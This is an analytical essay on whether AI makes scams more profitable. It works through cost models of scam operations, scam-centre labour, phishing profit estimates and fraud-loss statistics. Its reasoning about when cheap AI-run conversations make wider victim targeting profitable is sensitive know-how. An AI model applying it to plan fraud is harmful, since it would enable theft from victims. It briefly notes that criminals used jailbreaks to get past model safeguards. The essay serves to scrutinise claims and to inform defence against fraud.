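| c | Cost per contact | USD 0.05 |
| h | Cost per conversation | USD 20 |
| F | Fixed costs, such as premises and software | USD 5,000 |

The payment is Chainalysis's average for 2025, and the other values are invented. With these values, 1,000 people reply and 20 of them pay. The gang takes USD 55,280 and keeps USD 44,224 after laundering. It spends USD 5,000 on contacts, USD 20,000 on conversations and USD 5,000 on fixed costs, so its profit is USD 14,224.

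| What changes | Revenue (USD) | Profit (USD) | Profit compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55,280 | 14,224 | 1 |
| A conversation costs USD 2 instead of 20 | 55,280 | 32,224 | 2.3 times |
| The gang contacts 4.5 times as many people | 248,760 | 81,508 | 5.7 times |
| Both | 248,760 | 162,508 | 11.4 times |
| 4.5 times the contacts, but fixed costs rise to USD 70,000 | 248,760 | 16,508 | 1.2 times |

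In the second row, AI more than doubles the profit while revenue stays the same, so Chainalysis's comparison would show no effect. The last three rows all have 4.5 times the original revenue, but their profits differ by a factor of almost ten.

The cost of conversations affects profit more than the cost of messages does. Profit would rise by 35 per cent if AI made messages free, but by 127 per cent if it cut the cost of a conversation by 90 per cent.

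### Herley's argument about gullible victims

The effort a conversation takes also affects whom a scammer wants to talk to. Cormac Herley, one of the two Microsoft researchers behind the critique of cybercrime surveys, explained this in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), long before chatbots could carry on a scam conversation. Herley began with the emails on a website that collects scams, where 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34 per cent named some other West African country. This was puzzling because many people associate Nigeria with scams, and a scammer could easily name a different country.

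Herley argues that the email is meant to put most people off. Sending it costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up hours of a scammer's time. People who chat for two weeks and then realise it is a scam are false positives, who take up as much time as a victim but pay nothing. An absurd story gets fewer replies, but the people who do reply are much more likely to pay.

In Herley's notation, a successful attack brings a net gain G and a failed one costs C. If a person's chance of paying is P, the scammer should attack only if P·G > (1 − P)·C, or equivalently P > C/(G + C). When 1 per cent of people would pay, attacking everyone is worthwhile only if the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attack.

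The gang in the example keeps about USD 2,211 of each payment, which corresponds to G + C. At USD 20 per conversation, it should talk only to people with at least a 0.9 per cent chance of paying. At USD 2, the threshold drops to 0.09 per cent, so many more people are worth talking to.

Suppose the gang can choose between two opening emails. The absurd one gets 1,000 replies and 20 payments, as before, while a more plausible one gets 5,000 replies and 30 payments.

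| | Profit at USD 20 per conversation | Profit at USD 2 per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd email | USD 14,224 | USD 32,224 |
| Plausible email | A loss of USD 43,664 | USD 46,336 |

A scammer with human staff does better to send the absurd email, but one with cheap automated conversation does better to send the plausible one. Switching to AI and the plausible email raises revenue by half, even though the AI is no more persuasive than the staff and the share of conversations that end in a payment falls from 2 to 0.6 per cent. So AI could raise both revenue and profit while lowering a scam's success rate per conversation, and experiments that compare AI with people one conversation at a time would not show this.

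Cheaper conversations also make a scammer less likely to run out of money before finding a victim. Herley imagines a scammer with USD 10,000 who spends USD 20 per attack in a population where one person in 1,000 would pay. The money covers 500 attacks, and the chance that none of them succeeds is about 60 per cent. At USD 2 per attack, the same budget covers 5,000 attacks, and that chance falls below 1 per cent.

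If attacks cost nothing, Herley's filtering argument would no longer apply and scammers should attack everyone, as spammers more or less do. But *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether language models will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace, points out that an AI scammer still spends tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on every conversation. Herley's condition for profit therefore still applies, with the cost of tokens replacing wages. The scheme makes money only if tokens are very cheap, if most conversations are with people who will pay, or if the payoff is high enough to cover the conversations that bring in nothing.

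Herley also suggested using the argument against scammers by flooding them with fake victims. Volunteers called scambaiters already did this by hand, mostly for fun. AI makes fake victims cheap too, but it also reduces how much money scammers lose on them. In the example, 4,000 fake victims would cost the gang USD 80,000 at the old price per conversation and USD 8,000 at the new one. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models this as an arms race in which scammers use AI to screen out fake victims and defenders keep improving their agents to evade the screening.

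### What tools and messages cost

Writing messages was already very cheap in 2023. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) estimated that a hacker could use Claude to generate 1,000 personalised emails for USD 10 in under two hours, or one cent each. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts the cost in 2026 at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Heiding and colleagues spent about four cents per email in their 2024 trial, but that included searching the web for information about the recipient.

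At these prices, generating the text is probably one of the smaller costs of contacting someone. Scam centre workers told Gressel and colleagues that the identities they used for social media and dating profiles cost USD 70 to 100 each. If a platform bans a profile after 500 messages, a USD 70 identity adds 14 cents to the cost of each message, many times the cost of generating the text with AI.

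Fixed costs can be low as well. A trafficking victim in Cambodia heard from a team leader that a copy of a fake investment website, with source code and versions for laptop, tablet and phone, cost a little over USD 200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Interpol also describes fraud as a crime with low start-up costs. Live face-swap software is expensive, however, at up to USD 10,000 according to Group-IB. That price matters little to a large operation but would use up most of the small gang's profit in the example, so a small gang has to be fairly sure that the software will work.

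### Labour in scam centres

Gressel and colleagues give the most detailed account of what AI might save. They mapped a division of about 300 people in a compound in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had drawn and staffing data that human resources staff had confirmed. About 260 of them (87 per cent) found fraud victims and built their trust. The other 13 per cent managed the operation, took the fraud victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology.

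The researchers conclude that AI could readily take over the work of the 87 per cent, because it consists of scripted text conversations. But these workers probably account for a smaller share of costs than of staff, since most are there under coercion and the compound keeps them in debt by charging inflated prices for basic amenities. If each manager or specialist costs ten times as much as a chat worker, the 87 per cent account for only 40 per cent of the labour bill, and replacing all of them would save at most that. The 87 per cent figure also comes from a single division, and others may be organised differently.

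Insiders named cost as the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying AI companies for access to their models. An email costs a fraction of a cent, but a romance-baiting conversation lasts for weeks, and the model has to reprocess the persona, summaries of previous days and the latest messages for each reply. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built also used separate AI calls for tasks such as judging whether a silent volunteer would welcome another message. A syndicate already has the dormitories, scripts and workers, but it would need people to build and maintain such a system.

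The example in which AI cuts the cost of a conversation from USD 20 to USD 2 fits a fraudster who pays normal wages, or who works alone and values their own time. If the insiders are right, it doesn't fit these scam centres, where AI would have to pay for itself mainly by raising revenue. The workers' use of ChatGPT is consistent with this. The centre still had to feed and guard a worker for every set of conversations, but that worker could now write fluent Arabic or Portuguese. Some centres were also testing a system that drafted replies to several victims at once, which would lower the cost per conversation, but fewer than 35 per cent of the insiders asked about AI described such trials.

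The centres also filter victims much as Herley's argument predicts, but with questions instead of an absurd story. A worker in Myawaddy had to find out each target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. If conversation became nearly free, the centres would have less reason to drop people who expressed doubts, but they would still have good reason to drop those with little money.

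Even then, the last stage would remain expensive. Senior specialists get the money at this stage, and a mistake by one of them can waste weeks of work, so the syndicates don't want to give the job to software. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing it even if AI takes over the rest. If a centre automated only the earlier stages, its profit could then depend on how many specialists it could find.

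Scam centres still relied on people in early 2026. Interpol reported in March that they engaged hundreds of thousands of people and were still spreading. The number of nationalities trafficked into them rose from 66 in early 2025 to nearly 80 by the end of the year. Syndicates would be unlikely to recruit from more countries if software had made the workers unnecessary, though the need for new languages may explain part of the rise. The insiders' cost comparison dates from late 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for long, because AI prices have been falling and police raids add a cost to large compounds that a gang running its chats on rented servers wouldn't have.

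### Laundering

AI has no obvious effect on the cost of laundering. Someone still has to move the money, whether a person or a chatbot persuaded the victim to send it. According to Burns Koven, scammers have mostly cashed out through centralised cryptocurrency exchanges in recent years, but they increasingly use Chinese-language money laundering networks that advertise on the guarantee services. Herley points out that when victims pay from a bank account, criminals have to recruit and manage money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts.

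The laundering fee still affects how much a gang's profit grows in proportion when it uses AI. The example assumes a fee of 20 per cent. If laundering took 40 per cent, the gang would make only USD 3,168 without AI. Cutting the cost of a conversation to USD 2 would then raise its profit to USD 21,168, or 6.7 times as much, compared with 2.3 times at the lower fee. The saving is USD 18,000 in both cases, but the ratio is higher at the 40 per cent fee because the original profit is smaller. A very large profit ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the original profit.

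### A fifty-fold gain in phishing

That question applies to an estimate by Heiding and colleagues, who used the click rates from their trial to calculate a phisher's profit per hour. They multiplied the click rate by the chance that a click leads to money and by an average payoff of USD 136. They then subtracted the cost of sending the email and the wage that the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job. For a phisher on an average Russian wage of USD 5.47 an hour, they got these results:

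| Share of clicks that lead to money | Profit per hour, human experts | Profit per hour, AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −USD 4.60 | USD 17.90 |
| 2.35% | −USD 2.00 | USD 94.80 |
| 7.9% | USD 6.10 | USD 338.60 |

In the bottom row, AI raises profit more than fifty-fold. In the other rows, the experts would earn more in an ordinary job, so they make no profit and a multiple can't be calculated. At the average American wage, the experts lose money in all three cases, and the AI also loses money in the least favourable one.

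All of the gain comes from saving time, not from persuasion. AI and experts got the same click rate, so in the bottom row each email brings in about USD 5.80 with either method. Heiding and colleagues assume that an expert needs 30 minutes per email and that the AI takes up one minute of a person's time. The AI therefore brings in 30 times as much revenue per hour. Subtracting the phisher's wage raises the ratio to over 50, because the experts' hourly revenue is small.

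The 30 minutes are hard to justify, because the table combines the time needed for a personal email with the click rate of a general one. The figure is close to the 34 minutes the researchers needed when they looked up four targets and wrote to each by hand. But the experts' email in the trial was the same for everyone, so they had to write it only once. If they spent half an hour on it and sent it to 100 people at the same success rate, they would make over USD 1,100 an hour, more than three times as much as the AI. Heiding and colleagues fairly warn that a single text would work less well on a larger and more varied audience.

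The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which the researchers acknowledge probably makes all their profit estimates too high. This omission also inflates AI's advantage. If each click required ten more minutes of work with either method, the AI would make about USD 48 an hour and the experts USD 4.40, and the gain would shrink from over fifty-fold to eleven-fold. It would shrink further with a faster human. In the trial at a German university, the expert spent seven minutes per email and got more than twice the AI's click rate. With those times and click rates, the same formula gives AI an advantage of less than five-fold, even without any follow-up work.

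Two other inputs are guesses. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for how often a click on a phishing link leads to money, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. The fifty-fold gain assumes a rate of 7.9 per cent, which is the rate for food and beverages and the highest of any industry. The USD 136 is an industry estimate that might be reasonable for a stolen password, but it is a small fraction of Chainalysis's average scam payment.

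The hourly figures also exclude the cost of building the system, which the researchers put at USD 16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. A phisher on Russian wages would have to target 2,859 people to recover that cost at the highest success rate and 54,123 at the lowest. This supports the idea that AI favours large operations, although a gang that rents a ready-made tool can avoid most of the expense.

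*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, an earlier analysis from 2023, had even less evidence. It estimated the economics of emails based on automated research before its researchers had tested the method. They assumed a success rate of 66 per cent, the same as for traditional targeted emails, and a negligible cost for the research. The cost turned out to be about right, but the click rate in the 2024 trial was only 54 per cent.

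### How far criminals have adopted AI

Users of fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large English-language dark-web forum similar to Reddit, rarely mention AI, which is not what one would expect if AI multiplied profits for anyone who used it. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine of these communities for 32 AI-related terms, including "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". Of about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026, 1,102 (0.3 per cent) contained at least one of the terms.

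Mentions of AI became about 20 times as frequent after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but 62 per cent of them were in the hacking community. The community on attacking banks had three mentions in eight years, and the one on money laundering had five, the first in February 2025. This is consistent with AI having done little to make laundering cheaper.

A keyword search only finds people who mention AI, though, and someone who uses a chatbot to write messages may see no reason to mention it. Sundriyal and colleagues also assigned each community to one stage of fraud, so a tip posted in the general fraud community about running scams with AI counts as shared technique, not execution. The fraudsters on Dread mostly discuss stolen cards, forged documents and bank accounts, and are not the people who run romance-baiting compounds.

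For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) gathered 97,895 threads containing AI-related terms from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of forum posts and read more than 3,000 of them closely. The threads dated from November 2022 to December 2025, and they later added material up to July 2026. They found a great deal of interest in AI, but patchy adoption and little sign that it had transformed anyone's business. They advise governments and industry not to panic.

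Criminals in these forums used AI mainly for schemes that were already automated and earned very little per unit, such as spam websites, social media bots and mass-produced e-books, some of which brought in a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers also used it to talk to more victims at once or to make a few conversations more convincing. One seller of deepfake sexual content described answering messages in a cloned voice, which helped people trust him. He paid for a better computer and software only once he had money to invest, so some of his spending on AI resulted from his income, though it may also have increased it.

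AI also created costs. Mainstream models had safety measures, so users had to look for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and after 2024 these often stopped working within days. Bot operators increasingly used racks of real phones and connections routed through private homes to get around platforms' restrictions on devices.

Forum members widely adopted Claude for programming from January 2026. Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting improvement as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush or profit multiplier". Many members announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Some supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

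This is good evidence against the idea that anyone who picks up an AI tool will earn several times as much, but much weaker evidence about the operations in Chainalysis's comparison. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and note that closed groups and larger criminals may behave differently. They found little on commercial fraud with deepfakes and suspect that more professional gangs keep it to themselves. People who have found a profitable method also have a reason not to share it. By contrast, all the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT every day. AI seems to be widely used in large organisations that already have scripts, victims and launderers, and much less rewarding for people who have none of these.

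The forums also show how competition can erase the gains from AI. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of to them, and that the rest had become suspicious of anything that looked automated. Others advised going back to human conversation and charging more for it. In the worked example, using AI to cut the cost of a conversation to USD 2 raises profit from USD 14,224 to USD 32,224. But if warier victims and more competitors reduce the share of people who pay from 2 to about 1.2 per cent, profit falls back to its level before AI, on about 40 per cent less revenue. A gang still paying USD 20 per conversation then loses money.

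## Whether wider fraud statistics show the same effect

Interpol applied a result about cryptocurrency scams to financial fraud in general. If AI makes all kinds of fraud far more profitable, losses should rise as fraudsters adopt it, and frauds that involve AI should account for a large share of the money. Checking this requires knowing both how much victims lost and which frauds involved AI, but most fraud statistics cover only the losses.

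### The USD 442 billion estimate

Interpol's figure for global losses comes from a consumer survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit that brings together police, regulators, banks, internet platforms and security companies. For GASA's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), the research agency Opinium surveyed 46,000 adults online in 42 markets. They said which of twelve kinds of scam they had experienced in the past 12 months and how much money they had lost in total, including any they later got back. None of the twelve categories concerns AI, so nobody can tell from the survey how much of the total loss involved it.

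GASA uses its American sample to show how it turned the answers into dollars:

1. Of 2,500 people, 558 (22.3 per cent) had lost money to scams.
2. The same share of the 267 million adults in the United States is 59.6 million people.
3. The average loss was USD 1,086.70, which gives USD 64.8 billion for the country.

Each American in the sample therefore stands for about 107,000 adults, and one person who truthfully reported a loss of USD 100,000 would add USD 10.7 billion to the estimate. To limit this, GASA dropped at least the highest 2 per cent of reported amounts, and up to 5 per cent in countries with many extreme answers. This makes the total steadier but removes the people who lost the most. If AI helps fraudsters take very large sums from a few victims, as in romance baiting, the estimate would exclude much of the effect.

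Interpol presents the USD 442 billion as losses "in 2025 alone". The American interviews took place between 26 February and 14 March 2025 and asked about the previous 12 months, so most of the losses date from 2024. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute (UNICRI), gives the period more accurately as 2024–25. The total covers only the 42 markets, which include China, India and the United States but not most of Interpol's member countries. It also covers only consumers, so it excludes money that companies lose to business email compromise.

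Shopping scams, such as paying for goods that never arrive, were the most common type in the survey, reported by more than half of the people who had encountered a scam. AI can save scammers less work here than in romance baiting, because a fake online shop doesn't need a long conversation with the victim.

### How changes in method move the total

A year earlier, GASA's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) put global losses at USD 1.03 trillion. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*, an angry critique on a telecommunications risk site, asks why nobody celebrated the drop to USD 442 billion. It argues that after a change this large, people should ignore the data until someone has examined the method. It also points out that Feedzai, GASA's partner on both surveys, sells AI fraud-prevention software.

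The methodology notes in GASA's 2025 report give an explanation, though Commsrisk complains that GASA offered none. GASA had stopped extrapolating from the surveyed countries to the rest of the world, cleaned the data more thoroughly, and set quotas for age, gender and region. It also warned readers to be careful when comparing the results with earlier years. Commsrisk's main complaint still holds, because totals from such different methods can't show whether fraud is growing. Interpol nevertheless cites the USD 442 billion as its first example of data indicating that the cost of fraud is "very high and growing".

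GASA changed its method again in 2026. According to its *Measuring What Matters*, people must now pick the kind of scam from a detailed list before they answer questions about money. Anyone who reports a loss then chooses a range and gives an exact amount, and people with larger losses must confirm both. GASA discards contradictory answers. It also discards losses greater than the household's annual income, unless the person mentions debt or gives a plausible explanation.

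Even this more careful account contains an arithmetic error. In its French example, GASA multiplies 2,901,896 victims by an average loss of EUR 1,573 and gets EUR 4.65 billion instead of EUR 4.56 billion. Someone probably swapped two digits. The EUR 90 million difference is small compared with the survey's uncertainty.

The stricter questions had a large effect. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026), a survey of 58,900 adults, found that 9 per cent had lost money, compared with 23 per cent in the 2025 edition. The headline of GASA's press release, *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026), features the 9 per cent figure rather than a dollar total. GASA has a dollar total for Asia alone, which CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* (2026) reports alongside experts' warning about AI.

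National fraud estimates can vary greatly with the method used, as they do in New Zealand. The figures below come from News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026). The article is AI-written, but its sums are correct.

| New Zealand | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| People who had lost money | 225 | 90 |
| Average loss | NZD 3,352 | NZD 1,623 |
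| Estimated national loss | NZD 3 billion | NZD 503.5 million |

The estimate of New Zealanders' losses fell by five sixths, although the share of adults who had encountered a scam barely changed, from 82 per cent in 2025 to 83 per cent in 2026. The new total is based on only 90 people, and its margin of error puts it anywhere between NZD 255.7 million and NZD 751.2 million. If AI had doubled real losses between the two surveys, the surveys could easily fail to show it.

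American polls suggest that the 2025 edition counted too many victims. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which about one adult in ten said that a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household in 2025. Gallup included people who had only given a scammer access to an account. GASA's figure for the United States, 22 per cent, is more than twice as high, even though it covers only people who had lost money themselves. The periods differ by most of a year, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

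### Notices, diffusions and police activity

Interpol also illustrates the scale of fraud with the 54 per cent rise in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions. It counted the valid messages that member countries published in 2024 and 2025 under its offence codes for financial and commercial fraud, and doesn't mention a code for AI.

The number of messages depends on what police do. If a gang uses AI to triple its takings but nobody identifies a suspect, the number of Notices doesn't rise. Police may issue several at once when they solve a case from years ago. Better training, or a new unit that uses Interpol's system more often, would also raise the count. If "valid" means still in force when Interpol did the count, some of the 2024 messages would already have dropped out because police had found the suspect or withdrawn the request. The rise would then look larger than it was.

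Regional differences are just as hard to interpret. Interpol attributes the majority of the messages to European countries in its key findings, but gives their share as 38 per cent on a later page. Either way, Europe could have more fraud, or its police forces could make more use of Interpol.

The cases that reach Interpol are also unusually large. Its financial crime centre supported over 1,500 fraud cases in 2024 and 2025, with reported losses of USD 1.1 billion, or roughly USD 730,000 per case. That is several hundred times the average loss of an American victim in GASA's survey. Trends in such cases may be largely unrelated to the frauds that most people encounter.

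Interpol also cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 77 per cent of business leaders reported an increase in fraud. In the same survey, 73 per cent said cyber-enabled fraud had affected them or someone in their network during the year. A leader with hundreds of contacts could truthfully say this even if such fraud were fairly rare.

### Chainalysis's yearly totals

Chainalysis's totals for all cryptocurrency scams don't depend on victims' memories or police priorities, and they cover the same kind of fraud as the 4.5 figure. The company estimates that scams took in about USD 12–13 billion in 2024 and USD 14–17 billion in 2025. The upper figure for 2025 allows for addresses that the company expected to identify later. The average payment rose from USD 782 in 2024 to USD 2,764 in 2025.

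Dividing each year's total by that year's average payment gives about 15–17 million payments in 2024 and 5–6 million in 2025, a drop of 60 to 70 per cent. This does not fit well with the idea that AI lets scammers reach many more victims. It also contrasts with Chainalysis's comparison, in which AI-linked operations received more payments than unlinked ones.

The calculation assumes that the totals and the averages cover the same payments, but Chainalysis may have calculated the averages from a subset of scams. The 2025 data were also less complete, though late discoveries would bring the number of payments back up to 15 million only if the additional USD 3 billion consisted of about 10 million payments averaging USD 300.

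Fewer payments don't necessarily mean fewer victims, either, because each victim may now pay in fewer instalments. The totals also include scams that don't use AI, which could have shrunk, perhaps because of police action, while AI-enabled scams grew.

Larger payments could mean that AI makes scams more persuasive. They could equally come from scammers choosing richer victims, or from a shift towards fake investments and away from scams that ask for small sums. The yearly averages don't separate these explanations.

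The totals allow another rough check. Chainalysis found in May 2025 that the share of scam money going to AI users had risen from a little over 20 per cent to 60 per cent. Suppose scams took USD 12.5 billion in 2024, with USD 2.5 billion going to AI users and USD 10 billion to everyone else. Suppose also that the only change in 2025 was more gangs switching to AI, until AI users received 60 per cent of the money.

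If switching multiplies a gang's revenue by 4.5, gangs that had been taking USD 2.1 billion must switch, and they now take USD 9.4 billion. AI users as a whole then receive USD 11.9 billion and everyone else USD 7.9 billion. The total for 2025 depends on how much AI helps:

| AI multiplies a gang's revenue by | Total scam revenue in 2025 (USD) |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 12.5 billion |
| 2 | 16.1 billion |
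| 4.5 | 19.8 billion |

Chainalysis's estimate of USD 14–17 billion corresponds to a multiplier between about 1.3 and 2.4. On these assumptions, AI raises revenue, but by much less than 4.5 times.

The assumptions are crude, however. The true multiplier is higher if total revenue would have fallen in 2025 without AI, and lower if it would have risen, as it had in earlier years. The 60 per cent figure may be based on a broader definition of AI use than the 20 per cent figure. Gangs can also take victims from one another, so AI might greatly increase the revenue of the gangs that adopt it without adding much to the total.

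### National figures

Official loss figures moved in different directions while AI tools spread. Interpol collects several of them, and the National Anti-Scam Centre publishes Australia's in *Continued action critical to combat fraud*.

| Country and source | Period | Reported losses | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, FBI | 2024 | USD 16.6 billion | Up from nearly USD 4 billion in 2020 |
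| United Kingdom, City of London Police | 2024–25 | About USD 3.5 billion | Up 33 per cent in a year |
| Australia, National Anti-Scam Centre | 2025 | AUD 2.18 billion | Up 7.8 per cent in a year |
| Singapore, Singapore Police Force | 2025 | About USD 721 million | Down from 2024 |

The American losses quadrupled in four years, but Interpol describes a steady increase since 2020, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. Something other than chatbots must have started the rise. AI may have helped keep it going, but the totals don't show how much.

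Interpol also reports that fraud made up 43 per cent of all estimated crime in Britain "in 2025", but the statistics it cites are for England and Wales in the year to December 2024. They count crimes, not money, so they would not show whether AI had made each fraud more profitable.

Criminals can use the same AI tools against victims in Singapore as in Britain, yet losses fell in Singapore. Australia's losses rose in 2025 but were still 29.7 per cent below their peak, which must have come before 2024. These figures show that other influences, such as banks' defences or the number of people who report a fraud, can outweigh whatever AI adds to losses. Losses might have fallen further without AI, so the figures don't show that it is useless to fraudsters.

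The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, estimates that online scams cost Americans USD 148 billion in 2025, including USD 6.3 billion from a "newly measured" category of AI-enabled fraud. The category includes convincing fake profiles and personalised conversations, which criminals can produce in large numbers. Because the category is new, the figure can't yet show a trend.

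AI-enabled fraud would then be only about 4 per cent of the total, compared with the 60 per cent that Chainalysis found for cryptocurrency scams. If Interpol's 4.5 ratio also applied here, AI-enabled fraud would account for 4 per cent of the money but only about 1 per cent of cases. That is hard to believe, because every scam-centre worker interviewed about AI reported using ChatGPT daily. The category probably captured only a small part of the fraud in which criminals used AI.

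### The African 55 per cent

Interpol reported a much higher share in August 2026, when it announced that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa. It attributed the figure to its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, which draws on survey data from 36 member countries. Interpol didn't explain in the announcement how the police decided whether AI was involved, or how it combined their answers.

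The way it combined them could make a big difference. Suppose one country has 10,000 cases and believes that 10 per cent involve AI, while another has 100 cases and believes that all do. The average of the two percentages is 55, but only 11 per cent of all the cases involve AI.

In the same announcement, Interpol calls AI readiness among African law enforcement agencies "alarmingly low". If so, many of the agencies that supplied the data may be poorly equipped to judge whether a criminal used AI. They could miss a message that a chatbot wrote, or mistake a person's well-written message for AI.

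Muncaster (2026), in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, adds that the report puts African cybercrime losses at USD 192 million in 2024 and USD 484 million in 2025, and names AI-powered scams among the causes. One large case can shift totals of this size. Interpol's March assessment describes a cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme that cost victims in at least 17 countries, including Cameroon, Kenya and Nigeria, an estimated USD 562 million, which is more than the recorded total for all African cybercrime in 2025.

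The 55 per cent also can't confirm the 4.5 figure, because it is a share of crimes, not money. If AI-enabled crimes brought in 4.5 times as much on average as the others, they would account for about 85 per cent of the losses. Interpol could test this by asking the 36 countries to report losses separately for cases with and without AI.

### Unreported fraud and unnoticed AI

Most victims never appear in police statistics. In GASA's 2026 survey, 9 per cent of adults had lost money but only 3 per cent had reported a scam to the authorities, so at least two thirds of those who lost money had not reported it. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, compares a record USD 15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of more than USD 500 billion a year.

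Interpol emphasises shame and fear of blame as reasons victims don't report fraud, particularly after romance scams. Thomson-DeVeaux reports that many American victims didn't think reporting would help them get their money back. Gallup found that 58 per cent of those who hadn't reported a scam were unsure where to do so, and that 65 per cent of all adults wouldn't know where to report a USD 5,000 loss. A publicity campaign or a simpler reporting website could therefore raise the official figures without any increase in fraud.

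Under-reporting distorts a comparison more when it affects one kind of fraud more than another, and AI may change who reports. Suppose fraud with and without AI each causes USD 100 million in losses. If victims report 10 per cent of the losses from AI-enabled fraud and 30 per cent of the losses from other fraud, the official totals will be USD 10 million and USD 30 million. AI-enabled fraud would seem to bring in a third as much as other fraud, although both bring in the same amount. The error would go the other way if victims of a convincing deepfake felt less ashamed and reported more often.

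In New Zealand, 49 per cent of scam victims found out they had been scammed only because a bank, a relative or someone else told them, up from 37 per cent in 2025, News Wire reports. These victims are unlikely to know whether the scammer used a chatbot. People who suspect a scam may look for the wrong signs. In GASA's 2025 survey, 27 per cent of adults said they checked offers for spelling and grammar mistakes, which AI can easily remove.

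Victims' reports are therefore a poor way to count AI-enabled fraud. If criminals use AI in 600 of 1,000 frauds but victims recognise it in only 40, the statistics will show 4 per cent instead of 60. An increase the following year could mean that criminals are using more AI, that victims have learned to recognise it, or that a reporting form now includes a question about it.

The cases that victims recognise as involving AI are probably unusual as well. Someone who transfers a company's money after a fake video call will learn about the deepfake when investigators reconstruct what happened, but someone who loses USD 200 to a well-written email will probably never find out that AI was involved. If police compared the average loss in cases marked as AI with the average in all other cases, the AI cases could be several times larger even if AI had no effect on how much victims paid. More reliable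 data would have to come from the criminals' side, such as seized computers and chat records, with investigators checking every case for AI and not only the spectacular ones.
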